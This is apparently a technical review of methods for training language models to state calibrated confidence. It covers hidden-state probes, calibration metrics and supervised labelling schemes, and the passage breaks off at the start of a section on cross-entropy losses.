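# Training Language Models to Express What Their Hidden States Hold: Auxiliary Losses for Confidence and Knowledge Source

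## What the losses are for, and how success is measured

A language model can answer a question and also estimate how likely its answer is to be right. That estimate is often too high, and researchers can often compute a better one from the model's activations. They have therefore tried to train models to output the better estimate, usually by adding a term to the training objective. Most of this work uses open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and questions that have short, checkable answers.

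Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a typical example in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. They asked the open model Qwen3-14B which British city was the first to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. The model answered York with a stated confidence of 85 out of 100, but the right answer is Glasgow. A simple classifier they had trained on the model's activations gave York a 66.5% chance of being right, which is also too high but closer. The two estimates differed much more on the tenth of 1,000 trivia questions where the model stated the lowest confidence. On those questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 67.5%, the classifier's estimate averaged 19.1%, and 14.1% of the answers were right.

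### Hidden states, probes and training

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position, it passes a vector of numbers through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, and each hidden state has 5,120 entries. The model converts the final layer's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token (the output distribution), picks a token, and repeats the process.

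The classifier in the York example is a probe, which is a small, usually linear model that reads one property from a hidden state. To build a probe for correctness, researchers have the language model answer thousands of questions, save the hidden state *h* at a fixed point in each answer, and mark each answer right or wrong. They then fit weights *w* and an offset *b* so that *p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*) predicts the marks, where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model does not change. A probe's accuracy must be interpreted carefully because, as *Not One Belief* (2026) cautions, the probe can learn the task from its training examples without revealing what the hidden state encodes. Using a probe also requires access to the activations, which a user who receives only text does not have. Training the model to write out the estimate removes that obstacle.

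Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on example texts. Its loss adds up the negative log probability that the model gives each token in an example, so lowering the loss makes the examples more likely. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weight matrix *W* and learns a correction *BA*, the product of two thin matrices. For a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 81,920 adjustable numbers instead of about 26 million.

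In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a reward function scores them. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, samples a group of answers to one question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two answers in a group of eight are right, each of them scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The calculation doesn't include stated confidence, so a lucky guess gets the same score as a well-founded answer, and a wrong answer gets the same score whether its stated confidence is 99% or 20%.

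An auxiliary loss fills this gap:

total loss = main loss + λ × auxiliary loss

The main loss trains the answer. The auxiliary loss penalises, for instance, a stated confidence far from a target, and the coefficient λ sets how much answer quality the training will trade for a confidence closer to that target. Both losses update the same model weights, so training the confidence can also change the answers. In reinforcement learning, the auxiliary term is a reward term instead of a loss. Some methods need no separate term because they write the desired confidence into the example texts and let the ordinary fine-tuning loss teach it.

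### Where the output can carry the information

One channel is the output distribution. If a model answers a multiple-choice question and puts probability 0.8 on the letter B, that probability can serve as its confidence. Free-text answers are harder because the probability of an exact string also depends on wording, such as whether the model writes "FBI" or "Federal Bureau of Investigation". *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) avoids this by asking the model a separate question, and uses two such measures. For P(True), the experimenter shows the model its own answer in a fresh chat and asks whether it is correct. For P(IK), short for "I know", the experimenter asks the model whether it knows the answer before it gives one. The paper reads both measures from the probabilities of two option letters, then rescales them on labelled questions before treating either as a probability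 of being correct.

A model can also state its confidence in the text, as a number or a phrase. Phrases read naturally but are hard to score. The survey *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that people use and understand "possible" for probabilities anywhere between 17% and 89%. Much of the training work targets numbers because they avoid most of this ambiguity and users can see them even when the interface does not show token probabilities.

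Finally, the model can emit a special marker, such as a token reserved for "unsure", or refuse to answer. This suits a system that passes doubtful questions on to a search tool or a person. However, a refusal reduces a graded estimate to one bit, and somebody has to choose the threshold. Accuracy on the remaining answers means little without the share of questions that the model answered.

### Calibrated to the truth, or faithful to the model's state

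A model's stated confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right, so that 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are correct. It is faithful when it matches the model's internal uncertainty, whether or not that uncertainty is itself calibrated. The literature often does not distinguish the two, and for many questions they do coincide.

Faithful and calibrated reports differ on misconceptions. Suppose the training data repeat a popular error so often that a model produces it every time, with internal activity that looks like that of a correct answer. A faithful report of confidence would then be perhaps 95%, while a calibrated report over a set of such questions would be close to zero. Xi and colleagues found something like this in a multiple-choice test. On questions where Qwen3-14B gave the same wrong answer however they ordered the options, the average probe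 estimate was still 0.67. Because this group was selected to include only wrong answers, the figure alone does not establish miscalibration, but it does mean that the probe detected little in the hidden state to mark these answers as errors.

A benchmark of questions that invite false answers gives cleaner evidence, because nobody chose its questions based on whether this particular model failed them. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) sampled ten answers per question from gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, and used the share that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. The calibration error of that share was 0.140 on ordinary trivia and 0.451 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that test for common misconceptions. If the model stated exactly that share as its confidence, the statement would be faithful to its sampling behaviour but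 would have the same calibration error.

Training on labels for whether answers are correct therefore pulls a stated confidence towards the truth, while training on the model's own agreement rate pulls it towards faithfulness. A probe falls between the two because it is trained on correctness labels but takes only the hidden state as input, so it cannot correct an error that leaves no trace there. Faithfulness is also difficult to measure because internal uncertainty cannot be observed directly, and each study has to choose an estimator for it. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the choice of estimator changed which mistakes counted as highly confident, with competition mathematics standing out under one and legal questions under another.

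### Scoring ten answers

Success has to be measured by discrimination as well as calibration. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its scale. An invented example shows how the usual measures treat each. A model answers ten questions, five at 90% confidence and five at 60%. It gets four of the first group and one of the second right, so half of its answers are right overall.

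To compute expected calibration error (ECE), answers are grouped into bins by confidence, commonly ten of equal width. Each bin's gap is the absolute difference between its average confidence and its accuracy, and ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the answers. For example, if half the answers are in a bin with average confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8, and the other half are in a bin with average confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.2, ECE is 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.8| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.2| = 0.25.

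AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. If the right answer has the higher confidence in 16 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 1, and 8 are ties, the AUROC is (16 + 8/2)/25 = 0.80.

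The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. Suppose a model gives five answers at 90% confidence, four of them right, and five at 60%, one of them right. At 90%, each right answer contributes 0.01 and the wrong one 0.81. At 60%, the right answer contributes 0.16 and each wrong one 0.36. The sum is 2.45, and dividing by the ten answers gives a score of 0.245.

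Replacing every confidence with 50%, the model's average accuracy, puts all the answers in one bin where confidence equals accuracy. The output is then perfectly calibrated, and ECE falls to zero. But every correct answer now ties with every incorrect one, so AUROC falls to 0.5 and the confidences are useless for deciding which answer to check.

| Confidence for the two groups | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
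|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, as stated | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.245 |
| 50% for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 80% and 20%, after rescaling | 0 | 0.80 | 0.160 |

Real results can come close to this degenerate case. Qwen3-14B gets 94.4% of the mathematics problems in MATH-500 right. Xi and colleagues measured an ECE of only 0.045 and an AUROC of 0.638 for its stated confidence on these problems, and they attributed the low ECE to the near-ceiling accuracy. Their probe, trained only on trivia, had a much higher ECE on the same answers, 0.398, but also a higher AUROC, 0.864.

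The Brier score reflects both properties. It equals a calibration penalty, minus a credit for separating right answers from wrong ones, plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. For the stated confidences, these parts are 0.085, 0.090 and 0.250. The penalty for overconfidence cancels nearly all of the credit, so the model's score of 0.245 barely beats the 0.250 it would get by always stating 50%.

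The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is best when the stated probability equals the true one. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Only the first term depends on *q*, and it is zero when *q* = *p*. Many natural-looking scores lack this property, including the absolute difference between confidence and outcome. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an average penalty of 0.42 under that score and stating 100% gives 0.30, so training on it would teach the model to overstate its confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) gives properness as the reason a Brier term in a reward favours confidences that match the real success rate.

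In the last row of the table, an adjustment after training maps 90% to 80% and 60% to 20%, which removes the calibration error and leaves AUROC unchanged. Any strictly increasing map leaves AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked. Temperature scaling, which stretches or compresses confidences with one fitted number, is a map of this kind. Isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls, can merge neighbouring values into ties and so change AUROC slightly, but it never puts a lower-ranked answer above a higher one. When Xi and colleagues fitted an isotonic map to Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on trivia, ECE there fell from 0.178 to 0.013 and AUROC stayed at 0.825. On three other question sets, the same map left an ECE of 0.274, and AUROC went from 0.715 to 0.714. Better ranking requires information that the stated confidence does not contain, and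 the hidden state is one place to look for it.

ECE tends to be too high on small samples. The probe's ECE on trivia was 0.015 over 10,000 answers but between 0.028 and 0.053 in random samples of 500. AUROC usually pools answers to different questions, so confidence scores that only separate easy questions from hard ones can get a high AUROC even if they can't identify the right answer among several to the same question.

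### From prompting to training

Training a model to state its confidence goes back at least to 2022, but prompting soon became the more common approach. Without further fine-tuning, Tian and colleagues asked five chat models that had been tuned on human preference ratings to state a probability. The stated probabilities were typically better calibrated than confidence estimated from how often sampled answers agreed. For gpt-3.5-turbo on trivia, calibration error was 0.140 using agreement, 0.068 using a stated probability, and 0.054 when the prompt asked for four guesses with a probability for each. The gains were less consistent for the open model Llama-2-70B-Chat, and on TruthfulQA the single-guess error for gpt-3.5-turbo was still 0.389.

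Later work gave reasons to change the weights as well. Stated confidence shifts with the elicitation method and the framing of the prompt, according to the review of earlier results in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026). Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence is a better predictor of whether a model will go on to submit its answer than of whether the answer is right, which rescaling can't fix. Stronger models can still be overconfident. In an audit of 2026 frontier systems, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98 but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the plain condition and mildly overconfident when the auditors buried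 the evidence.

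## Checking that the hidden states hold a signal worth training on

Training a model to express what its hidden states contain only makes sense if they contain information that its output lacks. A probe can test this before anyone changes the model's weights. The test needs a few thousand graded answers and a set of small regressions, and it sometimes finds no such information.

### Fitting and testing a probe

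The researcher first samples answers from the model, with the same prompt and sampling settings that the trained model will use, and grades them. Exact string matching marks some right answers wrong because of their wording, so *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used a second language model to compare each answer with the reference answer. The set also needs plenty of both right and wrong answers. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) selected questions so that neither kind made up more than 65% of the answers.

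The questions then go into separate groups for training, validation and testing. All answers to one question belong in the same group, because otherwise the probe can score well by recognising questions. Near-duplicate questions create the same risk. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, checked for it in arithmetic problems generated from shared templates. When they kept all versions of a problem on the same side of each split, AUROC changed by at most 0.003.

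The next choice is which hidden state to save. The state at the last token of the prompt can reflect only the question and the model's chances of answering it, while the state at the end of the answer, or at the token just after it, can also reflect the answer itself. For long reasoning, the probe can combine the states at many tokens. Sarfati and colleagues tried all 36 layers of a forecasting model, several positions in its reasoning and three ways of combining tokens. Probes that learned how much weight to give each token ranked forecasts well but were persistently overconfident. Probes that used how activations vary together across tokens ranked them equally well and were much better calibrated.

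For each layer and position, the researcher fits a logistic regression by minimising

−(1/*n*) Σ [*y*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*ᵢ)] + α‖*w*‖²

where *y*ᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *p*ᵢ is the probe's estimate and *w* holds its weights. The last term penalises large weights. Without it, a probe that reads 5,120 numbers could fit the marks on 2,000 answers perfectly, even if somebody had assigned those marks at random.

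The validation questions determine the penalty strength α, the layer and the position. Forty layers and four positions give 160 probes to choose from. The best of 160 scores will be partly luck, so the chosen probe has to be tested on questions not used to choose it. Gekhman and colleagues picked a layer using about 200 development questions and tested it on about 1,700 others. Kale reports choosing layers by their validation ECE, but the paper's main text describes only a 60–40 split into training and test questions. Some of the probe's reported advantage could therefore come from luck in the selection.

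On the test questions, the probe's baselines are signals already available from the output, including the stated confidence, P(True) and the average log probability of the answer's tokens. Using the raw stated confidence makes the comparison unfair for ECE, though not for AUROC. The probe was fitted to thousands of graded answers, so it has at least learned the model's overall accuracy, while the prompted model got no such feedback. Fitting an isotonic map from stated confidence to accuracy on the same training answers removes this advantage.

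### How much better the probe does

Kale asked five open models with up to 32 billion parameters to state their confidence twice, once after reading a question and once after answering it. The questions covered factual recall, logic and mathematics, with 1,800 in each domain. Answering first helped the open models only a little. In mathematics, the AUROC of their stated confidence rose from 0.59 to 0.62 and ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.28. Two proprietary models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gained more, and their average AUROC in mathematics rose from 0.61 to 0.77.

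Probes on the open models did better than the models' stated confidence, both before and after answering. After answering, the probes' AUROC was higher by 0.10 on factual recall, 0.07 on mathematics and 0.15 on logic. Before answering, it was higher by 0.11, 0.05 and 0.09, so part of the signal exists before the model starts its answer. The best-calibrated probes usually read the middle layers, around 16 to 24, and calibration often got worse close to the output. After answering, the probes' ECE was lower than that of the stated confidence by 0.17 to 0.18 on factual recall and logic, and by 0.06 on mathematics. Rescaling the stated confidence would probably shrink these ECE gains, so the AUROC gains are better evidence.

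Sarfati and colleagues' results differ a great deal from model to model. They mainly studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained with reinforcement learning to predict news events from retrieved articles. Some of the researchers work for Eternis, which developed the model. They also tested two general-purpose GLM models on forecasting and two versions of Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics. One of the Qwen3-8B versions had gone through DCPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains the reasoning and the stated confidence separately.

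| Model and task | Probe AUROC | Output AUROC | Probe ECE | Output ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, forecasting | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, forecasting | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, forecasting | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3-8B after DCPO, mathematics | 0.929 | 0.865 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

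In the forecasting rows, "output" means the raw stated confidence. In the mathematics rows, it means whichever output-based measure, rescaled or not, did best on that metric.

For the forecaster, the probe halves the calibration error but ranks forecasts no better than the stated probability does. Forecasts that the model put at about 93% came true 70% of the time, and those at about 75% came true only 44% of the time. A fixed mapping that lowers the high probabilities would correct most of this overconfidence without using the hidden states. However, the probe and the stated probability may not rank equally well on other kinds of questions. On questions from Al Jazeera articles, which differ from the training questions in theme and format, the stated probability had an AUROC of only 0.587.

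The GLM models look more promising, with probe leads of about 0.1 AUROC. But their reasoning sometimes already contained the final answer or a probability, which a probe on the reasoning could pick up. After Sarfati and colleagues removed those cases, the lead on GLM-4.5-Air was 0.110, with a 95% interval from 0.069 to 0.149. On GLM-4.7-Flash, only 423 usable forecasts remained and the lead was 0.055, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.111, so the true lead could be zero. In mathematics, the probe kept a ranking advantage even after DCPO trained the model's confidence, but the model's stated confidence was then slightly better calibrated once rescaled.

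The choice of labels matters as much as the choice of probe. Goel and colleagues gave models of 3 to 8 billion parameters multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier result with a wrong one. A probe trained to detect the planted error had an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model set-ups. When the same probe was used to predict which planted errors would turn a correct final answer into a wrong one, its AUROC was close to chance, between 0.47 and 0.53. When asked for a confidence score, the models gave only two values, and answers with the high value were wrong about as often as answers with the low one.

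This means that a near-perfect probe for "something in the context is wrong" can be useless as a source of confidence in the answer. To have the model report its chance of being right, a project has to fit the probe to whether the answer is right. The hidden states may still have held information about the final answer, since the probe had learned a different label. The planted errors also lowered accuracy by only 4 to 8 percentage points, which suggests that they spoiled few answers for the probe to predict.

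### Why the information does not reach the stated confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model computes its confidence only when prompted for it, mainly using Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's answer, a newline, and then more text ending in a colon, after which the model gave its confidence rating. In such a model, a token's hidden state can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the hidden state at the newline cannot depend on anything later, including the point where the rating is due.

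Even so, changing the state at the newline changed the rating. The researchers computed the average difference between hidden states on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, and added or subtracted it at one token and layer at a time. This worked best in layers 21 to 25 at the newline and in layers 30 to 35 at the colon. It had no effect at the token right after the newline. They also copied the newline's state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, and the rating fell even though the question and answer stayed the same. Copying it from another high-confidence question changed the rating much less.

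A further experiment tested how information moves between the two tokens by blocking attention, the mechanism that lets one token use information from another. Blocking the colon's attention to the newline changed up to 21% of ratings, while blocking its attention to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than in a control condition. The model seems to form an assessment as it finishes its answer, store it at the newline and retrieve it later. The effects are partial, and Kumaran and colleagues regard this as the main route to a rating, not the only one.

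The stored assessment contains more than token probabilities. The newline's hidden state explained 38% of the variation in the ratings, against 10% for six token-probability measures combined. Yet the ratings predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.71, lower than the 0.75 for the answer's average token log probability. So the model does use a stored assessment of confidence to produce its rating, but that assessment is an imperfect guide to correctness. Probes could also decode correctness at tokens where interventions had no effect on the rating, so a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information.

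In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found that token probabilities and stated confidence each helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after accounting for the other. They describe both as "lossy readouts" of a richer internal representation.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, fitted two linear probes to the hidden states of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One predicted the model's accuracy on a question, measured over 50 sampled answers, and the other predicted the confidence it stated. On new questions, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the two probes' weight vectors stayed below 0.04 in every layer, meaning the vectors were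 nearly perpendicular. Moving a hidden state along the accuracy vector would therefore barely change the confidence probe's prediction. Miao and Ungar conclude that the hidden states contain information about accuracy but the model fails to express it.

However, a cosine near zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Two probes with perpendicular weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ can still give correlated readings if the hidden-state entries they use are correlated. The covariance of their readings is *w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₂, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. The probes also came from different prompts, one that asked only for an answer and one that asked only for a confidence.

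A second comparison computed the confidence and accuracy directions from differences between average hidden states instead of probe weights, and the results depended on the prompt. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine between the two directions was up to +0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response, the cosine went as low as −0.63, meaning the two directions partly opposed each other. A model that learns to write its answer and its confidence together would start from this less favourable arrangement.

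Instead of training the model, Miao and Ungar steer it at inference. They read the accuracy estimate, then shift the activations to move the stated confidence towards it, which improves calibration by a factor of four to seven.

### Correctness or recall

A probe trained on graded answers learns whatever in the hidden state correlates with being right. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that the probe mainly detects whether the model is recalling something about the subject of the question. Recall usually produces right answers, so the difference between detecting recall and detecting correctness shows up when recall produces a wrong one. For example, a model might answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because so much text links him to that city.

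Cheang and colleagues had LLaMA-3-8B complete 12,293 factual statements, of which it got 3,506 right. For each wrong completion, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how far the output distribution moved. They classed the 1,406 errors where it moved further than it did for the average right answer as associated with the subject, and the other 7,381 as unassociated. A probe on the last token separated right answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93, but from associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.69. The probability of the answer token did worse, at 0.86 and 0.49.

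They then fine-tuned the model to refuse, which is a crude form of the training this approach aims at. Each training set paired 1,000 errors of one type with refusals and 1,000 correctly answered questions with their original answers. After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new cases of that type, along with 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new ones. The training labels were correct for both types, but the model's hidden states held little it could generalise from for associated errors.

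The size of this gap partly reflects how Cheang and colleagues defined the groups. By their rule, an associated error depends on the subject more strongly than the average right answer does, so some resemblance to right answers is built in. They acknowledge this for the attention results, and found the same pattern when they corrupted the hidden states directly. Their last-token probe also read only the final layer. Kale's results suggest that a middle layer might have done better, though even 0.69 is well above chance.

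Associated errors were only 16% of all errors in this set. Among the most popular subjects, however, 14% of completions were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so associated errors made up nearly 30% of errors. Since people tend to ask about well-known subjects, the share in real use could be closer to 30%.

Gekhman and colleagues provide the best evidence on the other side. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, adding the correct answer if it was missing. They then paired every right answer with every wrong answer to the same question and calculated the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher.

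One of their questions asks which company made the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and P(True) was 0.98 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". The two correct and four incorrect candidate answers formed eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer scored higher in three pairs using token probability, five using P(True) and all eight using the probe.

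On about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, the probe scored on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best output-based measure. The advantage was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama-3-8B. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Familiarity with the subject cannot explain these results, because all the candidates answer the same question about the same subject. The hidden state must also carry information about the candidate answer. That information could still be the strength of the link between subject and answer, which is usually higher for true answers, and Gekhman and colleagues did not score associated errors separately. They also trained the probe on right and wrong answers to the same question and mostly used questions the model could answer, whereas Cheang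 and colleagues' probes had to separate right and wrong answers across different questions. The two results are compatible if hidden states carry some information about whether an answer is true, but much less when the error comes from a strong false association.

The *Inside-Out* result has two further limits for confidence training. The paper dropped stated scores after they performed poorly in early tests, so it compares the probe only with token probabilities and P(True). It also measures how well the probe ranks candidate answers, which is a different task from giving one answer a sensible probability. In the Volvo example, the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first but gave it a score of only 0.465.

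### When to stop

A project should stop if the probe ranks held-out answers no better than the best output-based measure. The comparison must use the same answers for both, and the confidence interval for the difference in AUROC should come from resampling whole questions, since several answers to one question are not independent. Small test sets leave small differences uncertain. With 500 right and 500 wrong answers to different questions, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.015, so a lead of 0.02 could easily be noise.

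If the probe beats the stated confidence only on ECE, applying an isotonic map to the stated confidence takes less compute than training and doesn't change the answers. This is the case for Eternis-Forecaster 8B, at least on questions like those it was trained on. GLM-4.5-Air passes the check, and GLM-4.7-Flash has too few clean test cases to decide.

A probe that passes on the pooled test set should then be tested on two harder sets, one of questions from a source it was not trained on and one of errors about well-known subjects. If its lead disappears on the errors, training on its estimates would teach the model to be confident in common misconceptions, and checking answers against a search tool is a better use of the effort.

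A linear probe can fail even when the information is present, though Kale also tried non-linear probes and they did no better. Training on graded answers may still work after a probe fails, because it can change the hidden states as well as the output. But this training would be teaching the model something new about its own errors, so it would probably need more labels and generalise less well.

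## Supervised losses on stated confidence, with labels from the model's answers

Supervised fine-tuning needs a target, which here is the confidence the model should have stated. No dataset contains this number, because it depends on the model. The most direct methods compute it from answers the model has already given. These methods don't use the hidden states, so the model has to learn during training which internal signal predicts the targets.

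### Three labels for the same ten answers

Suppose a model answers the question about the first British European City of Culture ten times. It says Glasgow, the right answer, seven times, York twice and Liverpool once. A right-or-wrong label marks each Glasgow answer right and each of the others wrong. A sampled-accuracy label is the share of the ten answers that are right, which is 0.7 here. An agreement label is the share that have the same meaning as the labelled answer, so it needs no answer key. It is 0.7 for Glasgow, 0.2 for York and 0.1 for Liverpool.

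| Answer | Times given | Right-or-wrong label | Sampled-accuracy label | Agreement label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasgow | 7 | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| York | 2 | 0% | 70% | 20% |
| Liverpool | 1 | 0% | 70% | 10% |

A right-or-wrong label needs only one answer per question, but it is noisy. If the model's true accuracy on a question is 70%, a label from one answer has a standard deviation of 46 percentage points. Averaging ten answers reduces this to 14 points, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 5. The noise can also average out across many similar questions, but only if the loss trains the model to state a confidence between 0% and 100% when their labels are mixed.

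Sampled-accuracy labels are less noisy, but they don't depend on which answer the model gave. In the example, they train the model to state 70% after York as well as after Glasgow. A model that reproduced them perfectly would state higher confidence on easy questions than on hard ones, but the same confidence for every answer to a given question, right or wrong.

Agreement labels do distinguish between the answers, but they train faithful confidence instead of calibrated confidence. If the model had answered York seven times out of ten and Glasgow, the correct answer, twice, York would get an agreement label of 70% but a sampled-accuracy label of 20%.

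### Accuracy on similar questions

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, introduced this kind of training with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They wrote 21 types of arithmetic task and divided them into sub-tasks by number format and number of digits. For each sub-task, they collected GPT-3's answers to 100 questions and labeled every answer with the share of the 100 that were right. This produced about 10,000 training examples.

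The label is the model's accuracy on similar questions, not its accuracy over repeated answers to one question. Lin and colleagues point out that an easy question can therefore get a low label even when the model answers it correctly. For example, GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong, so the label for "10 × 10 = 100" could be low.

They trained on addition and subtraction, where GPT-3's median accuracy was 21%, and tested on two other sets. The first had questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, and median accuracy on it was 65%. The stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220 on this set, better than the 0.374 for the probability GPT-3 gave its answer and the 0.341 for a constant confidence fitted to the training set. On the second set, multiplication and division, the stated confidence scored 0.155, no better than the constant (0.153) and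 worse than the answer probability (0.104).

GPT-3 also seemed to output only percentages that appeared in its training labels. Putting 50 examples in the prompt gave almost the same calibration as fine-tuning on 10,000. This fits Lin and colleagues' conclusion that the training relied on representations of uncertainty GPT-3 already had.

### Recalibrated agreement

Later methods computed a separate label for each question or answer. Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, start from agreement and use an answer key to correct it. Their procedure has four steps:

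1. The model answers each of 20,000 questions 100 times.
2. A program groups answers with the same meaning and computes each group's share. For multiple-choice questions it only has to extract the chosen option and standardise punctuation and capitals. Free-text answers would need another model to judge whether two answers are equivalent.
3. An isotonic regression maps these shares to the observed frequency of being right.
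4. The researchers sort the resulting probabilities into five equal bins, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", add the phrase to the answer, and fine-tune the model on the combined text.

If answers that the model gives in about 70% of its samples are right 55% of the time, each such answer gets the label "medium confidence". The map corrects the average overconfidence of these answers, but it cannot identify which of them are misconceptions, so York and Glasgow would get the same label if the model gave them equally often.

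Hager and colleagues compared the trained models with the same models prompted for a confidence phrase. For Llama-3.2-3B, AUROC was 0.743 with training and 0.548 with prompting on MMLU's exam questions, and 0.784 and 0.545 on SocialIQA's questions about social situations. For Ministral-8B, it was 0.693 with training and 0.587 with prompting on MMLU, and 0.632 and 0.539 on SocialIQA. The trained models also had a higher AUROC than a method that samples and groups 20 answers each time a user asks a question.

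Recalibration raised AUROC for Llama-3.2-3B on SocialIQA from 0.680 to 0.784, a larger gain than one might expect. An isotonic map never reverses a ranking, so the gain probably came from the binning. Recalibration changes which answers share a phrase, and therefore which distinctions the model can learn.

The training texts contain answers as well as confidence phrases. Some of these answers must be wrong for the model to learn when to state low confidence, but the ordinary fine-tuning loss also makes the model more likely to give those wrong answers. In a smaller model, adding up to two wrong answers per question raised AUROC from 0.723 to 0.751 but lowered accuracy from 52.9% to 44.9%, so the main experiments used at most one.

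The calibration questions also have to be new to the model. With FLAN-T5, which had already trained on them, the method's AUROC was 0.873, lower than the 0.892 achieved by recalibrating the token probability.

### Hedges without an answer key

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, use uncorrected agreement among the model's answers as the measure of confidence. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), is meant to change how a model words its answers but not the answers themselves. The model answers each question ten times, and a second model checks which answers contradict each other. The confidence in an answer is the share of the other nine that do not contradict it. In the City of Culture example, this is 6/9 for Glasgow, 1/9 for York and 0/9 for Liverpool.

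FUT turns each share into a hedge using a fixed table based on research into how people interpret hedging words. Glasgow would be "likely", York "almost impossible" and Liverpool "impossible". FUT either adds the hedge in a separate sentence or has another model work it into the answer. It then fine-tunes the original model on all ten answers. Right and wrong answers appear as often as the model produced them, so the training should do little to change how often the model gives each.

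Eikema and colleagues measured how closely the confidence conveyed by the wording matched the agreement rate, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. On PopQA, a set of trivia questions, the original OLMo2-13B scored 0.52, or 0.58 when prompted to express uncertainty. After training with hedges worked into the answers, it scored 0.78. The gain carried over to two other question sets, with scores of 0.76 and 0.77. Accuracy was 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points lower than the original model's with the same prompt.

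A misconception that the model repeats every time will probably still get the hedge "certain", and Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not stop a model from being confidently wrong.

A different problem is that readers would misunderstand the hedges for low agreement. The trained model called its own answer "impossible" on 34% of the PopQA questions, which sounds like a denial but only means that the model rarely repeats the answer. An answer that matches none of nine other samples can still be the model's best guess, and it may be right.

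### Cross-entropy on the confidence tokens

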